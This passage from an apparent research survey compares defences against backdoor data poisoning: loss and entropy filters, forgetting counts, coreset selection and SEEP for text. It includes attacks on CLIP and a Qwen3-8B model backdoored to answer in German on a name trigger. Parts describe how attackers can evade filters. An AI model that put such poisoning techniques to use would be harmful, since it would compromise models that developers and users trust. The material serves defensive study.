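Harvey measures the loss as C(1 − p), where p is the probability of the recorded label and C is a constant. This ranks examples in the same order as cross-entropy, so the choice of loss matters only when the method splits the data at a fixed value rather than taking the easiest half. Harvey splits at C/2, so an example becomes a suspect if p is above 0.5. When Zhao and Wressnegger used cross-entropy with a threshold of 5, an example counted as clean only if p was below about 0.007. The filter then discarded too many clean images, and accuracy under the patch attack fell from 93.3% to 89.9%.

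The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks poisoned 10% of the data, except the clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class.

| Attack | Success after Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poison found by Harvey | Harvey's precision | Success after Harvey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.4% | 100% | 55.7% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 1.2% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Blended image | 6.6% | 100% | 69.8% | 0.6% |
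| Clean-label | 0.8% | 99.9% | 60.7% | 0.5% |
| Different pattern for each image | 6.3% | 100% | 67.6% | 0.8% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 55.8% | 98.5% | 67.4% | 1.2% |

Harvey removed nearly all the poisoned images but also discarded many clean ones. Under the patch attack, its precision was 55.7%, so it discarded about 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. Average clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.7% without any defence to 93.6%. The procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

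Repeating the selection helps only if the first round favors poisoned examples. If the network learns the poison more slowly than the clean data, the easy half contains less than its share of poison, and further rounds may concentrate clean examples instead. This is unlikely at a poisoning rate of 10%, because the trigger then appears in thousands of images. Harvey was also tested at one lower rate, in a clean-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet that altered every picture of a single class (0.5% of the data), and it still found 99% of the altered pictures.

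### Image-text pairs

Models can also learn poison quickly when it makes up a much smaller share of the data. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions instead of class labels. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists of a matching pair similar. The attacker adds a trigger to some images and replaces their captions with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". In a set of 3 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned (0.01%), similarity rose much faster for the poisoned pairs than for clean ones, both when the trigger was a noisy patch and when it was noise blended over the whole image. This is probably partly because captions from the web are varied and often describe their pictures loosely, whereas the poisoned captions all name the same object.

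A clear gap between the averages did not give a reliable filter. Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP on 1.5 million pairs with 75, 300 or 1,000 poisoned ones, and flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity at a given epoch. How many poisoned pairs this caught depended heavily on the epoch. Late epochs worked well with 75 poisoned pairs but not with 1,000, and no single epoch worked in every case.

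A smaller selection, the 5,000 most similar pairs at epoch 8, contained 368 of the 1,000 pairs poisoned with blended noise. A random selection would have contained about three, so high similarity early in training was a strong sign of poisoning. But lowering the similarity of the selected pairs during training still left the attack success rate at 98.5%, because the other 632 poisoned pairs were enough to plant the backdoor. For a warped-image trigger, the selection contained 168 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs.

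The same study shows that poisoned pairs can be easy for one model and hard for another. As a baseline, the researchers scored 3 million pairs with an existing CLIP model that had never seen the trigger, and flagged the 10,000 *least* similar pairs. These included 65% of the 1,500 patch-poisoned pairs and 54% of those with blended noise. A street scene captioned as a banana is a bad match to a model without the backdoor, but a model in training can use the trigger to match them, and does so early. The baseline caught only 3 of 1,500 poisoned pairs when the attacker put the trigger on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, because those captions were true.

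### Curves that follow no single rule

Measured loss also depends on the type of backdoor. Gao and colleagues trained VGG16, another image network, on CIFAR-10 with a white square in the corner as the trigger. When the backdoor worked on every class, the average loss of the poisoned images stayed below that of clean images throughout training. When it was source-specific, the two curves overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher. The source-specific poisoned loss also fluctuated more than that of the every-class backdoor until about epoch 50, and less afterwards.

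Cover examples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label, probably explain why some poisons are learned more slowly. In Gao and colleagues' source-specific attack, twice as many images carried the trigger with a correct label as with the attacker's label, so the trigger alone is weak evidence for the target class. The network has to learn that an airplane with the trigger counts as an automobile while a ship with the trigger is still a ship, and it can't do this before it recognises airplanes. The poison therefore depends on the same slowly learned features as the clean data.

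Alex and colleagues compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at a poisoning rate of 1%, and found that the model learned some poisons faster than clean data, some more slowly, and some with a mixture of both. When they planted all seven at once, the loss for a single-pixel trigger stayed above the clean curves, and the loss for a patch followed them fairly closely. The loss for a pattern hidden in the image's frequencies started high and ended low. A filter that examines only one epoch could therefore miss an attack that it would catch ten epochs later, which is why their detector, BaDLoss, compares whole curves.

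Whether a trigger is learned faster or more slowly than clean data can depend on the poisoning rate. Alex and colleagues report that random noise blended over CIFAR-10 images is harder to learn than clean data at low rates but easier at high ones. The two-class calculation gives the same reversal, because each additional poisoned example strengthens the trigger's weight while the conflict with the content of each image stays about the same. An attacker who can choose the rate therefore has some control over the shape of the loss curve, and a defence tested only at a 10% rate may rely on the trigger being learned faster than it would be at 1%.

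### The conflicting Narcissus curves

Two papers published in 2025 report conflicting results for Narcissus, the clean-label attack with a computer-optimised trigger. Gao and colleagues found that the poisoned images always had a higher average loss than clean images. Alex and colleagues found that their average loss was higher until about epoch 10 and lower afterwards. Both groups poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 images, but their training runs were otherwise quite different.

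| | Gao and colleagues | Alex and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet18 | ResNet-50 |
| Batch size | 4 | 128 |
| Updates per epoch | 12,500 | 391 |
| Length of the plotted run | 400 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Attack success without a filter | 98.0% | 75.6% |
| Poisoned loss compared with clean loss | always higher | higher until about epoch 10, then lower |

The number of updates alone cannot explain the disagreement. Alex and colleagues made about 3,900 updates in ten epochs, and Gao and colleagues made that many within the first third of their first epoch. If the curves crossed after a fixed number of updates, Gao and colleagues should have seen the poisoned loss below the clean loss from the first epoch onwards, but they report the opposite.

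Batch size could also affect how much the network forgets between poisoned images. A poisoned image turns up about once in 500 updates with batches of 4, but about once in 16 with batches of 128. The updates in between contain no trigger, so with smaller batches the network may lose more of what it learned from one poisoned image before it is trained on the next. Alex and colleagues also switched off the usual random cropping and flipping of images during the logged run. The network can memorise the 25 poisoned images more easily when they are exactly the same in every epoch, which would help to bring their loss below the clean average.

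An average over 25 images is also sensitive to outliers. A single image stuck at a loss of 5 adds 0.2 to the average, which could be enough to keep the poisoned curve above the clean one late in training, when most clean images have a loss close to zero. Gao and colleagues' attack worked 98% of the time, so their network had learned the trigger even though the average loss on the poisoned images stayed high. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training runs that change one setting at a time.

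Both papers also report a high loss at the start, which is harder to explain. A trigger on a correctly labelled image adds evidence for the label, so in the two-class calculation it can only lower the loss. But the optimised pattern may obscure part of the natural content. The loss on these images would then be higher than on clean ones until the network had learned the pattern, which would produce the crossing that Alex and colleagues saw.

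### The effect of the surrounding data

The clean examples in a training set can determine whether the network learns the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, reported that adding clean data can make a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective. Their simplest experiment uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They took a small network that could already classify all ten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and labelled 7, together with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had not been poisoned in training, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

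Next they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, without the trigger and with correct labels. The poisoned share of the data fell sharply, but the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the quantity of clean data did not cause the rise.

The difference depends on which features of the poisoned images predict their label. If every 0 to 4 in the new data has a patch and the label 7, the network could use either the patch or the shape of the digit to predict the label. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shape and leave the patch. In both versions of the experiment, the network assigned almost all patched test digits from 0 to 4 to class 7. Clarke and colleagues measured behaviour after training, not loss curves, but this result suggests that the poisoned training images would end with a low loss in both versions.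 A low loss means that the network has learned the label, but not necessarily that it used the patch.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and trained a second copy on them, which never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the second copy answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect, and neither did mixing them with general instructions instead of clean number lists.

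Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. It predicts the fraction L of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The formula does not cover every result, since another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

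The poisoning rate alone is therefore not enough to tell how a network will learn a poison. In a training set of 30,000 number lists, German answers were most common (58.7%) when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and there were none when all the lists were poisoned. A data buyer who trains a model only on one supplier's files might find no sign of a backdoor, then create one by training on those files mixed with clean examples of the same task.

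## Do forgetting counts single out backdoored examples?

A model that learns a trigger quickly should rarely forget the examples that carry it, where forgetting means getting an example wrong after getting it right. Most direct measurements of this come from attack researchers, who study which poisoned examples are most effective at planting a backdoor.

### Forgetting among poisoned images

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the image network VGG16 on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. Each poisoned image had a faint pattern blended over it as the trigger and was labeled "airplane". The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

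They then removed some of the poisoned images and retrained. Random removal weakened the backdoor from the start. When they removed the least forgotten images first, the attack success rate hardly changed until 40% were gone, and it fell quickly only after 60%. The forgotten minority therefore contributes much of the backdoor's effect. By favouring such images, an attacker who knew the victim's network and training settings could reach the same success rate with 25% to 53% fewer poisoned images. For an attacker who didn't know them, the reduction was 14% to 59%. A follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), found a similar distribution, with about 62% of the poisoned images never forgotten, and again linked more frequent forgetting to a larger contribution to the backdoor.

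One likely reason is that a forgotten image's loss rises again, so the image keeps pushing the network to rely on the trigger. The forgetting count seems to depend on the individual image as well as its class. The images that Xia and colleagues selected often came from classes resembling the target, such as automobiles when the target was "truck", but random images with the same mix of classes worked no better than images chosen entirely at random.

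Adding more poison increased the number of images that the network never forgot, while the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same. Xia and colleagues think this is because the network learns the trigger more easily when more training images contain it. The poison's low forgetting counts are therefore probably less distinctive at low poisoning rates, where they would help a filter most.

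Neither study counted forgetting events for clean images. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, logged them for both clean and poisoned images. It reports that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In some cases with BadNets, the standard patch attack, the loss on poisoned examples was not lower than the loss on clean ones.

Toneva and colleagues found that 31.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images are never forgotten, which allows a rough estimate, although they used a different network and a longer run. Suppose a filter removes every never-forgotten image from a set of 47,500 clean and 2,500 poisoned ones. It would remove about 1,650 poisoned images and about 14,900 clean ones, a precision of 10%. The remaining 850 or so poisoned images would make up 2.5% of the reduced dataset, and they are the ones that contribute most to the backdoor.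 Flagging the most forgotten images instead would target the most harmful poison, but it would also flag the many clean images that are ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled.

### Ties in short training runs

Forgetting counts are whole numbers and can take only a few values in a short run. Wu, Han and colleagues, in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, point out that an example can have at most m/2 forgetting events after m epochs, since each event needs a correct prediction followed by a wrong one. They found the count almost useless for ranking poisoned examples early in training. The count also varies randomly between runs, so a stable ranking requires several full runs.

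The problem is worse for models that start from pretrained parameters. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) adapted CodeBERT, a model pretrained on program code, to recognise vulnerable code. They counted forgetting events for the poisoned candidates, which made up 0.5% of about 21,900 training programs. The triggers were small changes that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as a renamed function or a statement that never runs.

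For each of the five kinds of trigger, none of the candidates had three or more forgetting events, and at most 4.8% had two. When the trigger was a renamed identifier, 96.4% had none. Lee and colleagues attribute the low counts to short training, because a pretrained code model converges in three to five epochs. With one check per epoch, five epochs allow at most two forgetting events, so no example could have had three.

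A pool of this size contains 109 candidates. If 96.4% have a count of zero, 105 are tied and only four have higher counts. Any choice among the tied candidates is effectively random. Accordingly, Lee and colleagues found that selection by forgetting count took about 4.3 hours and rarely beat scores that took 56 minutes. They expect the same problem wherever developers briefly adapt a pretrained model, and suggest checking the distribution of counts before relying on them.

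The experiment did not test detection, and it counted forgetting events only for poisoned programs. Clean programs would also be limited to two events each. If most of them also had a count of zero, a filter for never-forgotten examples would discard nearly the whole dataset. Checking every example several times per epoch would allow higher counts but require extra passes through the data. A defender could record probabilities instead.

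### Keeping an informative subset

A coreset is a subset of a dataset chosen so that a model trained on it does about as well as one trained on everything. Researchers usually build coresets to save computation, and an established way to choose them is by forgetting count, keeping the examples that the model forgets most often and dropping those it never forgets. If most poisoned examples are never forgotten, this should also remove most of them.

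*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) builds a defence on this idea. With their earlier defence, Harvey, Zhao and Wressnegger had tried to split the data into clean and poisoned parts. They noted at the time that some clean images finish training with a loss as low as that of poisoned ones, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two groups exactly. A coreset does not have to contain every clean image, so the defender can discard the easy clean images along with the poisoned ones.

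They first tested existing coreset scores on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned by a faint picture of Hello Kitty. Three of the scores measure the model's uncertainty at a single epoch near the end of training. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes, the margin compares the two most likely classes, and least confidence considers only the most likely one. The other scores depend on the recorded label:

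- the forgetting count;
- GraNd, the size of the parameter change that an example calls for, measured on networks with random starting values;
- EL2N, the distance between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that gives the recorded label a probability of 1, added up over several epochs.

Training on the selected images gave nearly the same clean accuracy as training on the whole clean dataset. The uncertainty scores also lowered the share of poison below the original 5%. But only EL2N kept the attack success rate low, between 2% and 6%. The forgetting count gave stable results across runs but didn't remove enough poison to stop the attack.

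The distribution that Xia and colleagues measured suggests why. If 16.9% of 2,500 poisoned images are forgotten at least twice and all of them enter a coreset of 20,000 images, about 420 remain. They make up 2.1% of the coreset, less than half the original poisoning rate, but they are the most effective poison.

EL2N did not work against every attack. With WaNet, the warped-image attack, it left enough poison for a high success rate.

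### A sum instead of a snapshot

Zhao and Wressnegger also computed EL2N separately for each epoch and found that its success, like that of the uncertainty scores, depended on adding up the values across epochs. A coreset chosen from a single epoch sometimes contained very little poison, but more often a lot. The results worsened towards the end of training, as the gap in uncertainty between clean and poisoned images narrowed.

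Summing the scores over epochs helps in two ways. If an image's prediction is uncertain in one epoch by chance, that has little effect on a total over 40 epochs. The total also includes earlier epochs, when the network's predictions are already confident for many poisoned images but still uncertain for many clean ones. With the blended trigger and a coreset of 40% of the data, summed entropy and summed margin each left almost no poison in the coreset. Summed least confidence still left a lot, so summing does not work with every uncertainty score.

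Cumulative entropy gave the highest clean accuracy and the least poison of the three. Its formula is

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ norm( −Σ_c pₜ(c|x) log pₜ(c|x) )

where T is the number of epochs and pₜ(c|x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for the input x in epoch t. The inner sum is the entropy. With ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 10, or about 2.3, when all classes are equally likely. The function norm rescales the entropies within each epoch:

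norm(a) = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

where a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any training example in that epoch. Without this step, early epochs, when the network is unsure about almost everything, could dominate the total. Dividing by T does not change the ranking.

The hypothetical six-epoch run used earlier to compare forgetting with confidence gives the following averages. They are calculated without the rescaling and are in bits, so complete uncertainty between two classes equals 1.

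| Example | Forgetting events | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ambiguous, clean | 2 | 0.82 |
| Mislabelled | 0 | 0.54 |
| Backdoored | 0 | 0.07 |

Three of the four examples have the same number of forgetting events, but all four have different entropies. A coreset of the two most uncertain examples would exclude the backdoored one, but it would also exclude the easy clean one and keep the mislabelled one.

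### Warm-up, selection and cut-off

Cumulative entropy alone did not remove all the WaNet images, so the full method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), also changes how the network trains. It has three stages:

1. Warm-up. Train on all the data for 10 epochs and use the entropies from this stage to decide how many examples to keep.
2. Selection. Train for another 40 epochs. After each pass through the full dataset, partly unlearn the examples with above-average entropy, then measure the entropy of every example and add it to its total.
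3. Cut-off. Rank the examples by their totals, keep the chosen number from the top, and train a new network on them from scratch.

The size of the coreset is the number of examples whose cumulative entropy in the warm-up exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average entropy of the examples the network classifies correctly. Including wrong predictions in the average raises the threshold and shrinks the coreset. On Tiny-ImageNet, this reduced the coreset from 82% to 49% of the data and clean accuracy from 61.1% to 38.5%. Zhao and Wressnegger also let the defender fix the size in advance, for example at 40% or 50%.

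In the unlearning step, the method replaces each uncertain example's label with a much less definite target. On CIFAR-10, the recorded class gets a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine classes gets 0.09. This target keeps the network's confidence on the example low without training it to predict a wrong class. A penalty on large parameter changes and a lower learning rate limit the damage to everything else the network has learned.

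The unlearning step widens the gap between poisoned images and difficult clean ones, as long as the poison has below-average entropy. The network keeps learning the trigger from the full dataset, while unlearning holds back its learning of the difficult clean images. Against WaNet, the warm-up reduced the poison left in the coreset, and unlearning reduced it further.

### Results for eight attacks

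The table gives averages over five runs with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks poisoned 5% of the data, except the clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class. All of them succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABCS | Attack success, Harvey | Attack success, ABCS | Poison in the coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
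| Patch (BadNets) | 94.5% | 94.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.00% |
| Blended image | 94.5% | 94.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.00% |
| Clean-label | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.00% |
| Input-dependent pattern (IAB) | 94.5% | 94.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 94.0% | 94.1% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.20% |
| Invisible pattern for each image (ISSBA) | 94.5% | 94.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.00% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 94.7% | 94.1% | 39.6% | 3.0% | 0.19% |
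| Adaptive blend | 94.0% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 5.7% | 0.54% |

Several coresets contained no measurable poison, so the remaining attack success rates of about 1% are probably ordinary classification errors. The adaptive blend attack was the hardest to remove, and about 150 of its 2,500 poisoned images stayed in the coreset. Each poisoned training image in this attack carries only part of the trigger, and the attacker uses a stronger version at test time.

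ABCS is a poor detector by the usual measures. It kept about 55% of the images, so under the patch attack it discarded all 2,500 poisoned images and some 20,000 clean ones, giving a precision of about 11% and a false positive rate above 40%. The discarded images are therefore of little use for identifying which ones an attacker planted. Losing so many clean images hardly changed clean accuracy because many of the easy images in CIFAR-10 are redundant.

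The method depends on this redundancy. When Zhao and Wressnegger first reduced CIFAR-10 to its most informative half and then poisoned that half, ABCS kept about 76% of the images. Clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5% under the patch attack and from 93.9% to 92.0% under WaNet, which still succeeded 4.4% of the time.

On full datasets without poison, the procedure had little effect on accuracy. It reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and 61.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 62.2%. Because the final network trains on fewer images, the whole procedure took only about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

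Adaptively Splitting Defense did worse than ABCS even though it starts from ten known clean images per class. It left an average attack success rate of 8.8% over the same eight attacks, compared with 1.8% for ABCS.

### Poisons that the network learns slowly

ABCS assumes that the network's predictions on poisoned examples soon become confident. If those predictions have above-average entropy instead, the unlearning step holds the examples back along with the difficult clean images, and the cut-off makes them more likely to be kept. Zhao and Wressnegger tested several ways this could happen.

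Lowering the poisoning rate to 1% slows learning of the trigger. At that rate, a few poisoned images entered the coreset, but attack success stayed below 5%. Mixing four kinds of trigger in one dataset also slowed learning of the poison, but ABCS still reduced each trigger's success rate to about 2% or less.

Poisoning the images that a clean network found most uncertain had a larger effect. After filtering, the patch attack succeeded 1.3% of the time, WaNet 6.4%, the low-frequency pattern 8.2% and the adaptive blend 11.7%. This test is related to the selection study by Xia and colleagues, but it used entropy to choose the images, so it doesn't show how ABCS would handle poison chosen for high forgetting counts.

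ABCS failed most clearly when some of the poisoned images had random labels instead of the target label. The total poisoning rate remained 5%. The table shows attack success after ABCS for different shares of random labels. The last column shows attack success without filtering for the highest share.

| Attack | No random labels | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random | 50% random, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
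| Patch | 1.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 73.2% |
| Blended image | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 64.7% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 1.2% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 30.0% | 71.3% |
| Warped image | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 78.6% |
| Invisible pattern for each image | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% | 65.9% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 3.0% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 24.0% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive blend | 5.7% | 13.9% | 15.9% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

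Random labels make the trigger less predictive of the target class. If half of the trigger-carrying images have labels drawn evenly from ten classes, a network that relied only on the trigger would give the target class a probability of 0.55 and each other class 0.05. The entropy of that prediction is 1.68, or 73% of the maximum. If only 10% of the images had random labels, the entropy would be 0.50, or 22% of the maximum. For the blended trigger, Zhao and Wressnegger found that the poisoned images often had a higher average entropy than the clean ones during the first 30 epochs, whereas ABCS needs them to have a lower one.

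They emphasise the trade-off for the attacker, since random labels also weaken the backdoor. Without filtering, success rates fell from at least 95% to between 33% and 79%. But an attacker who expects the defender to use ABCS cares about success after filtering, which rose from 1.2% to 30.0% for the input-dependent pattern.

Source-specific backdoors are another likely difficulty, because their cover examples can make the poison slow to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested poison taken from a single source class at a 1% rate, and average attack success stayed below 5%. But they do not mention adding cover examples, so the test provides little evidence about true source-specific backdoors.

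### Clean images with wrong labels

The experiments do not include clean images with accidental label errors. The random-label test comes closest, but all of its wrongly labelled images also carried a trigger.

Entropy does not depend on the recorded label, so the effect of labelling errors is hard to predict. Early in training, a network may confidently classify a cat labelled "bird" as a cat, giving the image low entropy, like a backdoored one. As the network starts to memorise the wrong label, probability moves from "cat" to "bird" and the entropy rises, then falls once the network has learned the label. In the six-epoch example, the mislabelled image has a lower average entropy than the easy clean one after two epochs (0.29 against 0.68) and a higher one after six (0.54 against 0.32). The unlearning step could prolong the uncertain phase by stopping the network from settling on the wrong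 label.

ABCS would remove accidental label errors as a side effect if it discarded the mislabeled images, but their share would grow if it kept them. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, a coreset that kept 55% of the dataset, including every mislabeled image, would have about 18% wrong labels. A coreset based on forgetting counts carries a similar risk, because the most forgotten images can include many with wrong labels.

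## Does a map of confidence and variability expose poisoned text?

Developers usually build a text classifier by adapting a pretrained model for a few epochs, too few for useful forgetting counts. The probabilities logged during such a run may still help. SEEP, by He and colleagues, applied dataset cartography, the map of confidence and variability, to backdoored text.

On SST-2, a set of 67,349 passages from film reviews, the model was highly confident in the labels of most poisoned texts. It was also highly confident in the labels of many clean ones, since a plainly enthusiastic review is easy to classify. High confidence therefore narrows the search but doesn't separate poisoned texts from clean ones.

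### Inverse confidence

He and colleagues spread out the crowded end of the scale by replacing each probability p with 1/(1 − p) before averaging:

inverse confidence = (1/E) Σ 1/(1 − pₑ)

with pₑ and E defined as for confidence. The term is 10 when p is .9, 100 when p is .99 and 1,000 when p is .999. In the hypothetical six-epoch run, this turns a small gap between the easy clean example and the backdoored one into a large one.

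| Example | Confidence | Inverse confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean | .92 | 48 |
| Ambiguous, clean | .59 | 3.9 |
| Mislabelled | .31 | 2.8 |
| Backdoored | .99 | 687 |

Within a single epoch, p and 1/(1 − p) rank the examples in the same order, but their averages over several epochs can rank them differently. Among easy examples, ordinary confidence depends mostly on the worst epoch, usually the first, while inverse confidence depends mostly on the best one. For example, if one text has probabilities of .90, .999 and .9999 over three epochs and another has .98, .99 and .99, the second has higher confidence (.987 against .966), but the first has much higher inverse confidence (3,670 against 83). Inverse confidence therefore picks out texts on which the model becomes extremely certain, even if it learned others sooner.

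This also makes the score sensitive to a single epoch. One epoch at .9999 adds 1,667 to a six-epoch average, so an easy clean text with one such epoch would score higher than the backdoored example in the table.

### From seeds to neighbours

SEEP uses inverse confidence only to find a starting set, and it ignores variability. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, on the whole suspect dataset for three epochs and compute every text's inverse confidence.
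2. Take the 1% of texts with the highest scores as seeds.
3. Represent each text by the model's final hidden layer after the last epoch, and estimate from the seeds how densely they fill each part of this space.
4. For every text flagged so far, add its five nearest neighbours among the remaining texts.
5. Compute the average estimated density at the newly added texts. Repeat step 4 until it falls below 10⁻⁸.
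6. Delete everything flagged and train a new model on the rest.

The neighbour search assumes that poisoned texts lie close together in the model's representation and apart from clean ones. On SST-2, the representation contained two separate groups of outliers, and the seeds were needed to identify which group was poisoned because the groups' positions alone did not show this. As He and colleagues write the algorithm, it also flags the last batch of neighbours, even though that batch's low density stops the search.

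### Results for four attacks

He and colleagues tested four attacks, mainly at a poisoning rate of 20%. The attacks inserted rare tokens (BadNet), inserted a sentence (InsertSent), used a rare grammatical form (syntactic) or made word swaps chosen by a trained program (synonyms). The datasets were SST-2, AG News, OLID (tweets labelled offensive or not) and QNLI (pairs of questions and sentences, labelled by whether the sentence answers the question).

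Without a filter, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. The last column gives the baseline from a model trained without poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Attack | Poison missed | Clean texts flagged | Attack success after SEEP | Success in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 0.00% | 0.29% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 0.00% | 0.03% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SST-2 | Syntactic | 0.10% | 5.76% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
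| SST-2 | Synonyms | 9.53% | 5.73% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| OLID | BadNet | 0.11% | 2.58% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| OLID | InsertSent | 0.04% | 10.09% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| OLID | Syntactic | 0.38% | 9.83% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| OLID | Synonyms | 6.33% | 1.26% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| AG News | BadNet | 0.08% | 12.38% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| AG News | InsertSent | 0.11% | 22.95% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| AG News | Syntactic | 0.25% | 7.62% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
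| AG News | Synonyms | 0.62% | 10.55% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| QNLI | BadNet | 0.00% | 0.03% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| QNLI | InsertSent | 0.00% | 0.29% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| QNLI | Syntactic | 1.60% | 0.71% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| QNLI | Synonyms | 0.25% | 0.50% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

SEEP stopped both insertion attacks on all four datasets. It did best against the inserted sentence on SST-2, finding all of the roughly 13,500 poisoned texts and wrongly flagging about 16 clean ones. It did worse against synonym swaps. It missed about 1,300 poisoned texts on SST-2, and on OLID the attack still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 50% on a clean model.

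Removing wrongly flagged texts reduced accuracy only slightly. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points across the sixteen tests, even though SEEP discarded almost a quarter of the clean news items in one of them. SEEP always selects 1% of the texts as seeds, so it also deletes texts from a dataset without poison. In that case, accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which also starts from the examples that the model fits best, was much less consistent on the same data. It cut attack success to 1% or less in seven of the sixteen tests and left it above 92% in the other nine. It failed against all four attacks on OLID, but on AG News it stopped the syntactic and synonym attacks completely.

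### How much the training statistics contribute

Two further tests, on SST-2 and QNLI, show which parts of SEEP make it effective. In one, He and colleagues chose the seeds by ordinary confidence and kept the neighbour search. In the other, they dropped the neighbour search and used training statistics alone to remove the same number of texts as SEEP did.

| Dataset and attack | Poison missed, seeds by ordinary confidence | Clean texts flagged, seeds by ordinary confidence | Attack success, statistics alone | Attack success, full SEEP |
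|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, InsertSent | 20.7% | 26.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| SST-2, synonyms | 37.4% | 46.2% | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| QNLI, InsertSent | 10.5% | 19.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| QNLI, synonyms | 0.0% | 87.9% | 48.8% | 15.6% |

With ordinary confidence, the seeds included some clean texts, and the search then spread to their clean neighbours. On QNLI with synonym swaps, the search missed no poison because it flagged nearly the whole dataset.

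The statistics alone were enough against the inserted sentence but had almost no effect against synonym swaps on SST-2. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs more training to connect the swapped words with the target label, so many of these texts never reach extreme confidence. But a few do, and SEEP uses them to find the others. For this attack, SEEP mainly filters on internal representations, starting from examples identified in the training log.

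### Low poisoning rates and settings from one attack

He and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates with the synonym attack only. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Poisoning rate | SST-2, no filter | SST-2, SEEP | QNLI, no filter | QNLI, SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.9% | 26.3% | 95.1% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 21.3% | 98.2% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 17.6% | 98.8% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 97.7% | 29.4% | 99.2% | 15.6% |

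The attack succeeds 22.4% of the time on SST-2 and 13.4% on QNLI even against a clean model, so SEEP left little or no backdoor at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. At 1% on QNLI, the success rate was still 16 points above the clean model's. With Anti-Backdoor Learning it was 93.9%, although that method had stopped the same attack at every higher poisoning rate. He et al. attribute that failure to wrongly chosen seeds.

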